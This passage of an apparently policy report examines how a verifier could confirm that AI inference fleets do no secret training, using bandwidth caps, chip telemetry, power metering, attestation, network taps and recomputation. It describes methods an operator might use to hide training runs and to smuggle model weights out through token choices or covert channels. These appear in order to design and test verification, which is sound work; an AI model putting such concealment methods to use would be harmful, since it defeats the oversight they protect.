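A copy spread over 16 pods has 15 boundaries, and each token crosses them all twice, once on the forward pass and once on the backward pass. Training at full speed would therefore need 12,000 × 30 × 32,768 bytes, or about 11.8 gigabytes, a second for each pod. The cap allows 125 megabytes a second, and because routing is random, only a sixteenth of that, or 7.8 megabytes a second, arrives where it is useful. Training would therefore be about 1,500 times slower.

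If the operator could compress the data fourfold, the slowdown would fall to a factor of just under 380. Lucid gives about 350 as its lower bound and 1,000 to 10,000 as its central range. It also includes a case in which two further techniques, both unproven at this scale, reduce the slowdown to about 140. The slowdown is inversely proportional to the bandwidth cap, so raising the cap to 10 gigabits a second would make all these figures ten times smaller.

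Lucid acknowledges that an AI research tool generated the appendix containing these calculations. The arithmetic in the worked case is correct, but one of the inputs appears to be too high. The figure of 12,000 tokens a second implies that a rack has a peak of 720,000 trillion operations a second in eight-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis gives a figure of 5,000 trillion for the newer GB300 chip, so 72 of those chips would reach only half that peak. The most likely explanation is that the appendix used a rating for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips half of the calculations because some of the numbers are zero. Developers do not normally train large models this way.

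Correcting this would halve all the slowdowns, so the lower bound would be about 175 rather than 350. It would not change how long the restricted run takes, because the network, not the chips, limits its speed. With fourfold compression, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would occupy 10,000 racks for about four years. Those racks hold 720,000 chips, with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A government or one of the largest companies might own that many, but diverting them for that long would be very hard to hide.

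### What a cap leaves open

A limit on traffic between pods does not stop training inside one. A single GB300 rack still could not complete the largest runs, but at 40 per cent of its eight-bit peak it could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 80 days, and the draft treaty would ban training above that threshold. Limiting traffic between pods is therefore much better suited to enforcing rules about the very largest runs than a strict treaty, and each more powerful generation of racks would reach the treaty's threshold sooner.

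Lucid's figures also provide little information about models of today's size. By its lowest estimate, training takes eight bytes of memory per weight, so one pod's fast memory could hold everything needed to train a model with about 1.7 trillion weights. DiLoCo becomes practical again if every pod can hold a whole copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a low-communication run of a 405-billion-weight model needs 13.1 megabytes a second, about a tenth of Lucid's cap. Lucid says that the cap and the router would still prevent efficient training across many pods, but it gives no calculation for this case. It explicitly leaves models that fit in one pod to a later phase that would re-run samples of the work.

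This is a serious gap for targeted coverage, because a new model can be more capable than its predecessors without being larger. A tighter cap would help, but given Lucid's own estimate of image-heavy traffic, the cap could be cut by only about half. Scher and Thiergart's much lower limit offers more protection against low-communication training, but it would be too low for a modern rack, even one that handled only text.

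If the operator could decide which pods share a router, the slowdown might fall to a factor of about 25, or half that after correcting the chip rating. Lucid therefore proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. It would also limit the storage in each pod, because a copy of the model would need fewer pods if each had more storage.

All these calculations assume that the pods have no hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals, since even a link at 5G phone speeds could be enough for some distributed training. Lucid's plan includes cameras, custom server enclosures, spot checks and an initial inspection inside every machine. It gives no estimate of what this security would cost, which could be considerable for an operator with thousands of racks.

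Some kinds of training also need little communication by design. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention LoRA, which updates only a small fraction of a model's weights, and reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference and could therefore continue under a cap. They did not test either of these, or the experiments that account for much of developers' computing.

The abandoned export limit on chips' interconnect speed is another reason for caution. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the limit "too easy to game". Per chip, it was more than 100,000 times looser than Lucid's cap, so its failure doesn't show that a tight cap would also fail. But developers would have an incentive to design training methods that fit a cap, just as NVIDIA designed the H800 to fit the export limit. A regulator would have to review the cap as those methods improved.

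### Costs for operators

The network equipment should be one of the smaller costs. Lucid relies on ordinary components, and Scher and Thiergart expect manufacturers could adapt existing components with few changes. Reorganising the service around isolated pods costs more.

Lucid says that the most burdensome requirement for developers is to turn every pod into a "pure inference appliance". Many AI systems now search the web, run code or operate a browser, but none of that could happen inside such a pod. The model would output a short description of the action, software outside the pod would carry it out, and the result would return as a new request. Lucid thinks most text services could adapt with modest changes. Work that depends on interactive debugging, fine-tuning or direct database access would be much harder to adapt.

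Random routing increases the computation these tool calls require. An operator normally stores the results of processing a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process it again from the beginning. With random routing, the next request will probably reach a pod without those results. If an agent has built up 100,000 tokens of context and then makes 50 tool calls, the pods may have to process 5 million tokens instead of just the new ones. Moving the stored results between pods would not help, because at 100 kilobytes per token they would amount to 10 gigabytes, which would take 80 seconds to send at the cap.

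Lucid's appendix claims that the cap should be "operationally invisible to a compliant operator", but that claim doesn't apply to the whole design. The brief predicts that random routing will reduce performance under heavy load. It suggests letting a busy pod stop accepting new requests for about ten seconds, but limiting how many pods can do this at once, because an operator might otherwise use the pauses to steer messages.

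The operator also can no longer move chips freely between serving and training. Shortages of either kind of capacity would last longer, and the operator could no longer use racks that are idle before dawn for a large training run. Anthropic, which describes its computing power as one shared resource, would have to split it. An operator would therefore have to decide months ahead how many racks to restrict. It would probably choose this only if the exemption spared those racks from something more burdensome, such as inspectors with access to its code.

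## Detecting training from chip telemetry and power draw

A verifier could look for physical signs that training is under way, instead of limiting a hall's bandwidth to make it worse at training. Operators would probably prefer monitoring, because they could keep moving chips between serving and training. This works only if the measurements differ reliably between training and inference, even when the operator tries to hide the difference.

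### Why training leaves a trace

Training on a token takes about three times as much computation, and roughly three times as much energy, as only processing it, because training adds a backward pass. A training chip doesn't necessarily draw three times as much power, though, because a chip reading long prompts can be just as busy and get through more tokens. The extra energy therefore reveals training only if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip processed.

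A single snapshot of a chip's activity is also a poor guide to whether the chip is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured 286 non-training configurations, most of them inference, on an NVIDIA H100. In 101 of these configurations, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training.

The pattern of power draw over time is more distinctive. In a standard training run, all the chips compute at high power, drop to lower power while they exchange gradients, and then start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. In the model, the cycle repeats about once a second, computation takes up 55–80 per cent of it, and power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. Thousands of chips do this together, so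 the rise and fall can show up in the power supply of a whole site.

Inference has no such common rhythm, because each copy of the model responds to its own requests and the many independent rises and falls largely cancel out. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) draws the same contrast between synchronised training and inference driven by varied requests.

POLCA, a study of Microsoft's cloud data centres, found that training left only about 3 per cent of power capacity to spare, because the servers reach their peaks together, while inference left about 21 per cent, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). This is good evidence that the two uses differ in practice, but POLCA's purpose was to fit more servers on the same power supply, and it didn't test whether an outsider could identify them.

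### Readings from the chip itself

NVIDIA's chips already report telemetry, which is information about their own condition. Rahman and Tajdari read nine values once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip through its connection to the server. None of these readings contains model weights or prompts.

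The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as scientific computing and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, they deliberately disguised what the chip was doing. They built a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of hundreds of simple decision trees, and gave it 166 statistics from each 30-second window of readings.

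The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of training windows and mistook 3.06 per cent of the others for training. It was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on a GPU model left out of its training data, so a verifier might not need new examples for each new chip.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of concealment methods. They left each family out of the classifier's training data in turn to simulate an unanticipated method. Detection averaged 92.2 per cent, but five families fell below 90 per cent. Detection was 87 and 43 per cent for the two families whose designers could study the classifier's inner workings, and the lowest result among the other families was 59 per cent.

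Once the classifier had examples of a method, it detected that method every time, but a real verifier would have to discover the method first. Rahman and Tajdari describe an operator having access to the classifier as a disaster scenario, comparable to infiltrating the regulator. This seems too optimistic, since they have published their classifier and a large operator could easily build a similar one. A verifier should assume the operator knows roughly what the verifier is looking for.

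Detection was more reliable for jobs that run on several GPUs at once, as frontier training does. It was at least 99.6 per cent in all four families of such jobs, probably because communication between the chips provides additional evidence. However, the tests used at most eight GPUs in one server and did not include a service answering many users at once, which is the main work of an inference fleet. The 3.06 per cent false-alarm rate may therefore be quite different in practice.

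All these results depend on readings that nobody can forge. A cloud provider monitoring a customer can often get such readings, because the customer controls only its own software. But an operator that reports on itself controls the whole machine, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if protected hardware signs the readings.

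Monfared and colleagues explore a method that doesn't need trusted counters. An outside party sends the chip timed puzzles, and a slow answer suggests the chip is busy with something else. This could help check a claim that a chip is idle, but it can't show whether a busy chip is training or serving users. The puzzles also use power and computing time.

### Probes on the power cable

A verifier can measure the current flowing into a chip instead of relying on the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 openly available models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in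 its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of each step, when the chip mostly moves data in memory and the current drops.

Such fast measurements were largely unnecessary. Gargiulo and Kulp still achieved about 95 per cent accuracy after reducing the sampling rate 256-fold. A slower probe would be cheaper and might be less intrusive. Researchers have used physical emissions from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text, so an operator could reasonably object to a very detailed recording.

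Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four concealment methods, in another 680 recordings. They tested each method against a classifier that had been given examples of the other three but not of that one. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of training for three of the methods, and 48–88 per cent for the fourth, depending on the model. A further check raised the fourth figure to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers designed that check with this method in mind, so it may not work against new ones. The methods reduced training speed by 28–69 per cent.

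Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach on another single H200. He fitted his monitor only to recordings of the operator's declared work, which was inference and idle time, and it flagged anything else. On the test day it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

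The chip was busy for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is very uncertain. Kimpson also used only one model, with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Even so, the margin between declared work and hidden training was small.

The method depends heavily on the original recordings. If they leave out one kind of declared work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly whenever that work runs, and if they accidentally include training, it may miss hidden training entirely. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings and occasionally test the monitor with known training. The recordings would also have to span several days, because brief recordings from one day led the monitor to flag 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors would have to repeat this work often for a large fleet that changes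 its models and software every few weeks.

### False alarms in a large fleet

Accuracy figures can give a misleading idea of how many alarms would be correct, because most chips in an exempt fleet would presumably be doing what the operator says. Suppose that 100,000 chips are serving users and 1,000 are secretly training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, each 30-second window would produce about 989 true alarms and 3,060 false ones. Only 24 per cent of the alarms would be correct:

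989 ÷ (989 + 3,060) = 0.24

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97 per cent of alarms were correct, largely because 62 per cent of the runs were training. In the imaginary fleet, only 1 per cent of the chips are training. With 2,880 windows in a day, the verifier would receive nearly 9 million false alarms. It could demand more certainty before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

Pooling several windows makes detection much more accurate if the classifier's errors are independent across windows. For example, the verifier could count a chip as suspicious only if the classifier flags at least five of the ten windows in a five-minute period.

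| Rule and assumption | False alarms among 100,000 inference chips | True alarms among 1,000 training chips |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged window | 3,060 | 989 |
| Five of ten windows, with independent errors | 0.6 | 1,000 |
| Five of ten windows, with errors always on the same chips | 3,060 | 989 |

Real errors probably fall between the last two rows, and there is evidence that they cluster by type of work. Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of these windows but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely.

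Some operators use separate machines for reading prompts and generating answers. A classifier that misclassifies prompt reading as training would flag the same machines all day, and longer monitoring would not correct the error. The verifier could ignore those machines, but they would then be an obvious place to hide a training run.

Software changes could also cause classification errors on many chips at once. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* finds that processing long prompts in smaller pieces changes the share of time a chip is fully busy but hardly affects peak power. According to *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), POLCA manages inference clusters by capping their power and locking chip frequencies. If an operator introduced either change across its fleet, a classifier fitted to older readings might suddenly become less accurate.

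A frontier run occupies whole racks, so the verifier can also combine results across chips. In an average window, the classifier would flag about two chips in a 72-chip rack that serves users and about 71 in a rack used for training. If errors were independent across chips, looking for racks with more than half their chips flagged would produce almost no false alarms. But chips in the same rack often run the same model and software, so the classifier may well misclassify many of them at once.

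Misses can also cluster in one version of a concealment method. Rahman and Tajdari's 43 per cent detection rate is an average over three versions, so one version could have escaped nearly every time, and an operator would presumably use that version on all its chips. If every window instead had an independent 43 per cent chance of detection, the classifier would flag a chip about 43 times in 50 minutes. An ordinary inference chip would have about three flags, so the difference would soon be clear.

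An alarm from any of these systems is therefore better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation. But the number of investigations has to be manageable, and one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours amounts to more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips.

### Meters for a whole site

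Metering the power supply of a hall or site would need far fewer sensors. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated data, because power measurements from real facilities are proprietary. Their detector looks for a strong, persistent rhythm in the total power. The detector has to track changes in the rhythm, because slow chips, heat and network congestion all affect how long a training step takes.

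The detector divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of every rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second in each frame. It then picks one rhythm per frame to form the path with the highest score, which is the average strength along the path minus a penalty for each change in rhythm. The best path for ordinary inference usually has a low score. Researchers developed this technique for sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which also involve finding faint, drifting signals.

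When no one tried to conceal the training, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of training runs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of five-minute windows at sites doing mainly inference. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately. A fairly basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

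A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined all the windows in a day, which reduced the target to one false alarm per thousand site-days.

The concealment results favour the verifier. The researchers tried eight methods of hiding training at 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95 per cent of windows at 43 of them. The most effective method they found, a variant tested separately, hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, however, the combined test caught 87 per cent of the runs that used this method. Most of the remaining 13 per cent would probably have escaped no matter how long the verifier watched.

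That method also needed 93 per cent more computation for the same training result, or 81 per cent more after the researchers tuned it. Another method hid 55 per cent of windows, but it needed 267 per cent more computation, and the combined test detected every run within six hours.

With 93 per cent overhead, the earlier example run of 325,000 H100s over 90 days would need about 627,000 H100s for the same period. An operator would find it much harder to leave that many chip-hours out of its accounts. But Kimpson and colleagues measured this overhead on a model with 30 million weights, and it could be much larger or smaller for a frontier model.

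The simulation also assumes that training steps take roughly a second. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model on 100 GB300 racks, each step took about 21 seconds, or 0.05 cycles a second. The detector does not search for rhythms that slow, so it might miss this run even if the operator hid nothing. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. They also leave out training that has no synchronised steps. Low-communication training might partly fall into that category, because its groups of chips need not be synchronised with one another.

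### Small runs and similar loads

In the main simulation, the training run accounts for 90 per cent of the power used for AI, but a run in a mixed hall might account for much less. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the share to as little as 20 per cent and still detected every run. The other 80 per cent consisted of smaller training and fine-tuning runs, though, so this test is weak evidence about a small run in a hall that mainly serves users. In a separate test, their classifiers detected every run when the run and unrelated work each drew half of the metered power.

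Smaller shares may also be detectable, because the power swings of synchronised training chips add up in full, while the combined fluctuation of independent model copies grows only with the square root of their number. Suppose 5,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are training and the rest serve users, with each copy of the model running on eight chips. If training chips drop their power by 30 per cent in every step, the site's total falls by about 1.5 per cent. If the power draw of each inference copy typically fluctuates by 40 per cent, that of nearly 12,000 independent copies together fluctuates by only about 0.4 per cent.

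This idealised calculation assumes that the signal reaches the meter. Some operators may install batteries or other equipment to smooth their power demand, because large swings cause problems for the electricity grid. In the simulation, a power supply that removed most of the variation near the training rhythm roughly halved detection. If equipment flattened the load completely, a site meter would detect no signal, and the verifier would need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

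Loads other than training can have a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested five such loads, and every version of their classifier flagged each one as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. Three could plausibly occur at an honest site: a repeating non-AI calculation, inference requests that arrive in regular bursts, and a cycle in the chips' own power controls. The other two were calculations that resemble training but never update a model. Large batches of offline inference may also be mistaken for training.

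A verifier could keep a list of each site's periodic patterns that have causes other than training, as gravitational-wave researchers do for interference from their instruments. Inspectors would need access to the equipment to compile the list, and a dishonest operator might try to make training resemble one of the listed patterns.

### How much computation a meter can rule out

A power rhythm can suggest that training is happening, but it doesn't show how much. Total energy seems a natural way to measure that, since every calculation uses some. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) investigated how tightly an energy reading limits the amount of hidden computation. They describe power as P = r × F + P₀:

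| Symbol | Meaning | Can the power meter see it? |
|---|---|---|
| P | Total power | Yes |
| F | Operations per second | No |
| r | Energy per operation | No |
| P₀ | Power for everything else, such as idle circuits and cooling | No |

The energy a chip uses per operation varies. In a case study of NVIDIA's A100, declared 16-bit work could use from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, so the same energy reading could correspond to one amount of computation or to nearly twice as much.

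If the verifier knew only the power draw and the declared number format, the largest amount of hidden work it couldn't rule out was between 41 and 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use a faster number format. With all the additional restrictions studied, it fell to 5.9 per cent. Reaching that figure would require the verifier to re-run the declared work, make assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, and know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish independently.

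Even 5.9 per cent of the largest operators' holdings is a lot of chips. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their single-chip result applies to a whole fleet, but if it did, 5.9 per cent of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents would be about 295,000, nearly enough for the 325,000-chip example run. Energy readings can support compute accounting but are much too imprecise to replace it.

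### Choosing where to measure

A verifier that measures farther from the chip needs fewer sensors and has to trust less of the operator's equipment, but each reading mixes more kinds of work. The table uses the earlier hypothetical hall of 100 GB300 racks, which has 1,800 compute trays.

| Measuring point | New sensors | What the verifier must trust | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own readings | None | The chip, its firmware and the software that passes on the readings | The operator may be able to forge them |
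| Probe on each tray's power supply | 1,800 | Its own probes, and that nobody has moved or bypassed them | Inspectors need access inside every rack |
| Meter on each rack | 100 | Its own meters, and that all the rack's power passes through them | One reading combines 72 chips |
| Meter on the hall's supply | 1 | Its own meter, and that no equipment smooths the load first | Training may be a small part of the total |

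There is little evidence for the middle rows. The H200s in both probe experiments were plug-in cards with their own power cables. A GB300 tray holds several chips, and neither experiment tested a single probe on more than one chip. None of the studies tested a rack meter on real equipment.

Combining power measurements from different points would make forgery harder. If the chips in a rack report their own power, their total should be consistent with the reading from the rack's meter. Rahman and Tajdari tested this on a small scale by comparing a desktop computer's GPU readings with those of a smart plug. For normal AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU reported. Some of the disguised training runs raised the difference to 180–230 watts because they kept other parts of the computer busy.

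The least intrusive way to provide targeted coverage would be to put a meter on each exempt hall and ask for rack or chip readings only after an alarm. This would work best for operators that keep large training runs out of those halls. If the exempt halls also ran fine-tuning jobs or small experiments, the meter would regularly detect legitimate training, and the verifier would need other evidence to judge how large each run was.

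## Workload attestation, network taps and recomputation

An alarm from a power meter gives a verifier a reason to ask what the chips were doing, and the operator then needs a convincing way to answer. It could provide signed reports from the chips, or let the verifier repeat some of the work. Such evidence can support three different claims:

1. The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, the low-level software that controls it.
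2. The chip ran a particular program.
3. The chip did nothing else.

An exemption for inference fleets depends on the claim that the fleet did no undeclared work, which verification researchers call completeness. An operator could prove that every chip in a hall is genuine and that all of them served users during the day, yet still have used them to train a model that night. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared work was what the operator said it was from checking that a known data centre did no undeclared work.

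### How a chip signs a report

Attestation uses a pair of cryptographic keys: a private key kept inside a protected part of the chip, and a matching public key given to the verifier. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data, before running that firmware. This process is called measured boot. The chip signs the hashes with its private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that they came from that chip, then compares them with the hashes of approved firmware.

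NVIDIA offers GPU attestation for free as part of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for companies that own or rent its data-centre chips. A small program on each server collects readings such as power, temperature and utilisation. It also sends signed measurements from the GPUs to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The service runs this check daily or on request.

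Passing an attestation check supports the claim that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. It doesn't show which model the chip ran or whether the chip was training it. NVIDIA describes only the integrity measurements as signed, so the utilisation readings don't carry the same assurance.

Fleet Intelligence would also be an incomplete register, because a server appears only if someone installs the program on it. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If Tom's Hardware's chip counts for Colossus 1 are right, only the site's 20,000 GB200s, about 9 per cent of the total, would qualify. The H100s and H200s belong to the older Hopper generation.

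### From firmware to programs

To show that a chip ran a particular program, a signed report must cover the inference software and the model as well as the firmware. Confidential computing is a starting point, since it runs code in a protected environment meant to keep out even the machine's owner. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a developer could use such an environment to prove that it ran a certain safety test or avoided a certain dataset, without showing anyone the model.

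The H100 supports confidential computing on a single GPU, but one copy of a trillion-weight model needs at least eight GB300s. O'Gara and colleagues say protecting several GPUs together would probably require encryption hardware on the fast links between them. They list proofs covering many GPUs and servers as an open research problem.

The protection may also fail. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments in Intel and AMD processors, and have broken NVIDIA's version at low cost. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. This is a serious limitation when the party under suspicion keeps the chips in its own building for years.

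Even a secure report could mislead a verifier if the program does more than its description suggests. For example, a program the verifier approved for inference might accept instructions that make it compute gradients. Baker and colleagues list checking a program's code despite deliberate obfuscation among the unsolved research problems.

Proving from inside the chip that workload reports are complete would also require a meter that counts all the chip's work. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak does about 10<sup>21</sup> operations in a 30-day month. If a tamper-proof counter recorded that total and signed reports covered 9.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, 1 per cent would be unaccounted for. The verifier would need these figures from every chip, because an operator could report on some chips and hide others.

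### What FlexHEG would add

The proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would meter the operations an AI chip performs. Ansari describes a separate "guarantee processor" that sits with the chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor monitors all instructions and data going to and from the chip, so it can count operations without double-counting.

A single enclosure is easier to protect than circuits scattered across a chip, but one successful attack could defeat the whole mechanism. Ansari also notes that the published work doesn't address how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

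A cheaper approach would adapt the performance counters already in H100s, which track operations, memory accesses and traffic on the chip's links. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because the counters are debugging tools that firmware can access. It might be enough for domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip meters. The development and deployment times given earlier imply that widespread use is five and a half to eight years away, even if the leading chip firms start now. Operators would also have to replace or modify their existing chips to qualify for an exemption that relies on FlexHEG.

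### Recording what enters and leaves

Network taps work with existing chips because they monitor the cables. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that combines taps with recomputation. The design is for an agreement between rival governments that don't trust each other's hardware.

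The operator declares which models it runs and keeps a log of what its machines did. A passive splitter copies the light from each fibre that connects a group of servers to the outside world, and a simple device hashes the traffic. Only the hashes go to the verifier. They don't reveal the prompts or answers, but they let the verifier detect later changes to the operator's records. The operator receives a copy of the device's output and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the device isn't leaking anything else.

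The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching traffic and log entries to an isolated cluster inside its facility. This cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the inference with the declared model and compares the results. Cankaya recommends at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The sets must agree before any result leaves the cluster.

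An operator that can't produce the traffic behind a hash fails the check outright. If the recomputed answer differs, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

Taps don't directly prevent undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar device to stop the results from getting out. For a secret training run, this could be nearly as good as preventing the work, because the new model would be of little use while its weights remained in the hall. If the operator used it to answer users' requests, the answers would fail the comparison with the declared model.

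Taps around small groups of servers would also make a large training cluster difficult to assemble, because any gradients exchanged between groups would cross a tap. Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred accelerators for inference. A group of 300 GB300 chips, running at 40 per cent of its eight-bit peak, would take more than five years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

An operator might try to send results past the taps by radio or through tiny fluctuations on a power line. Cankaya thinks it is far more realistic to hold these hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would take about 250 years to send. A 100-megabyte set of fine-tuned weights would take nine days, and a 4,000-character summary of an experiment about half a minute. Taps are therefore much better at containing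 a secret frontier model than the findings of secret research.

Explaining all the legitimate traffic is another problem. The monitored links also carry administrators' sessions, file transfers and messages that coordinate the servers. Any traffic that the verifier can't reproduce or explain could hide a result. Cankaya does not settle how feasible it is to require an explanation for all outgoing traffic.

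### Why the answers don't match exactly

Repeating an inference request can produce a slightly different result even on hardware that nobody has tampered with. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010.

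The order of calculations can depend on the chip type, the software, how the operator has split the model between chips, and how many requests the chips process together. A tiny difference in the results can change which word the model outputs when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

One response, used in *DiFR* (2025), is to accept small differences and test whether they are plausible. According to Cankaya, this method replays a finished answer efficiently, the way a model reads a prompt, and can detect whether the operator used a more heavily compressed version of the model than it declared. Compression matters for compute accounting because if the compressed version needed only half the chip time, the operator would have half its declared chip-hours left for other work. Cankaya says statistical tests like this can already give a pass or fail with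 high confidence.

Tolerating differences, however, leaves room to hide information. An operator could choose between two plausible words to send a secret bit to an accomplice posing as a customer. DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion output tokens on the day described earlier. At that volume, an operator hiding one bit in every token could send out a terabyte, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each, in 48 days. At one bit per thousand tokens, it would take about 130 years. Whether the taps can stop a trained model from being smuggled out therefore depends largely on how strictly the verifier compares answers.

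Cankaya instead proposes reproducing the original rounding exactly. The operator avoids calculations whose order is unpredictable and records the details that affect rounding. Of these details, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log it for every pass through the model. The verifier can then reproduce the arithmetic on a different kind of processor.

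Cankaya has demonstrated this in software for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The demonstration suggests that operators could make their services checkable without slowing them. But the software is an unoptimised proof of concept, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger and run across many chips.

### How many checks are enough

A verifier doesn't need to repeat much of the work. If a fraction *p* of the operator's records are false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

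1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table uses Cankaya's figures for the largest share of records that could still be false, at 95 per cent confidence, after every check has passed. The last column applies those shares to a fleet of 5 million H100-equivalents, about the size of Google's at the end of 2025. This calculation assumes the verifier samples by chip-hour, so that long jobs count for more.

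| Records checked | Largest share that could be false | Equivalent number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 147,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 49,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,500 |

The number of random checks needed to detect a given percentage of falsely recorded chip-hours is the same whatever the size of the fleet. If Google recorded the 325,000-chip example run as inference, 6.5 per cent of its chip-hours would be falsely recorded, and 45 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them.

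These figures assume that every check of a false record exposes it, and they apply only to records that exist. If an operator leaves a training run out of its log, the verifier cannot sample it, so recomputation can show that the declared work is real but not that the declaration is complete. The verifier still has to compare the declared work with the fleet's total capacity.

Recomputation helps with that comparison because it shows how much computing the declared work should have taken. Cankaya proposes simulating how the work would occupy the chips and comparing the result with the number of tokens the chips produced. This would help expose an operator that declares more chip-hours than a job needs. Cankaya says others are working on the method but have not yet published it.

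### Proofs of work and of memory

The operator may also say that some chips were idle. A verifier can test this with the timed puzzles mentioned earlier, a form of proof of work that takes a known amount of computing to solve and very little to check. Monfared and colleagues suggest large matrix multiplications, because these use the same circuits as AI models and are hard to offload to an ordinary processor or a distant data centre.

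Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s says that they are busy 70 per cent of the time. The verifier sends enough puzzles to fill the idle 30 per cent, and the chips solve enough to account for 28 per cent. If recomputation has confirmed the declared work, at most 2 per cent of the fleet's capacity could have gone to other work. Over a 30-day month, that is 1.44 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak.

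The limit is less impressive over a year because it would add up to about a quarter of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By Epoch AI's conversion, keeping the equivalent of 28,000 otherwise idle H100s busy with puzzles could also take up to 29 megawatts. An operator could cheat by solving the puzzles on undeclared chips nearby. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

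A proof of memory limits how much data a secret training run can keep. The verifier has the operator fill the chips' memory with data that looks random, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If the chips answer too quickly to have recalculated the data, they must have stored it. That leaves no room for anything else, so a secret training run can't save its weights and has to start again.

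Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports early tests of this method. Engineers wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and ran speed tests on a server processor and an H200 GPU. They estimate from these results that wiping a GB200 compute tray, excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes.

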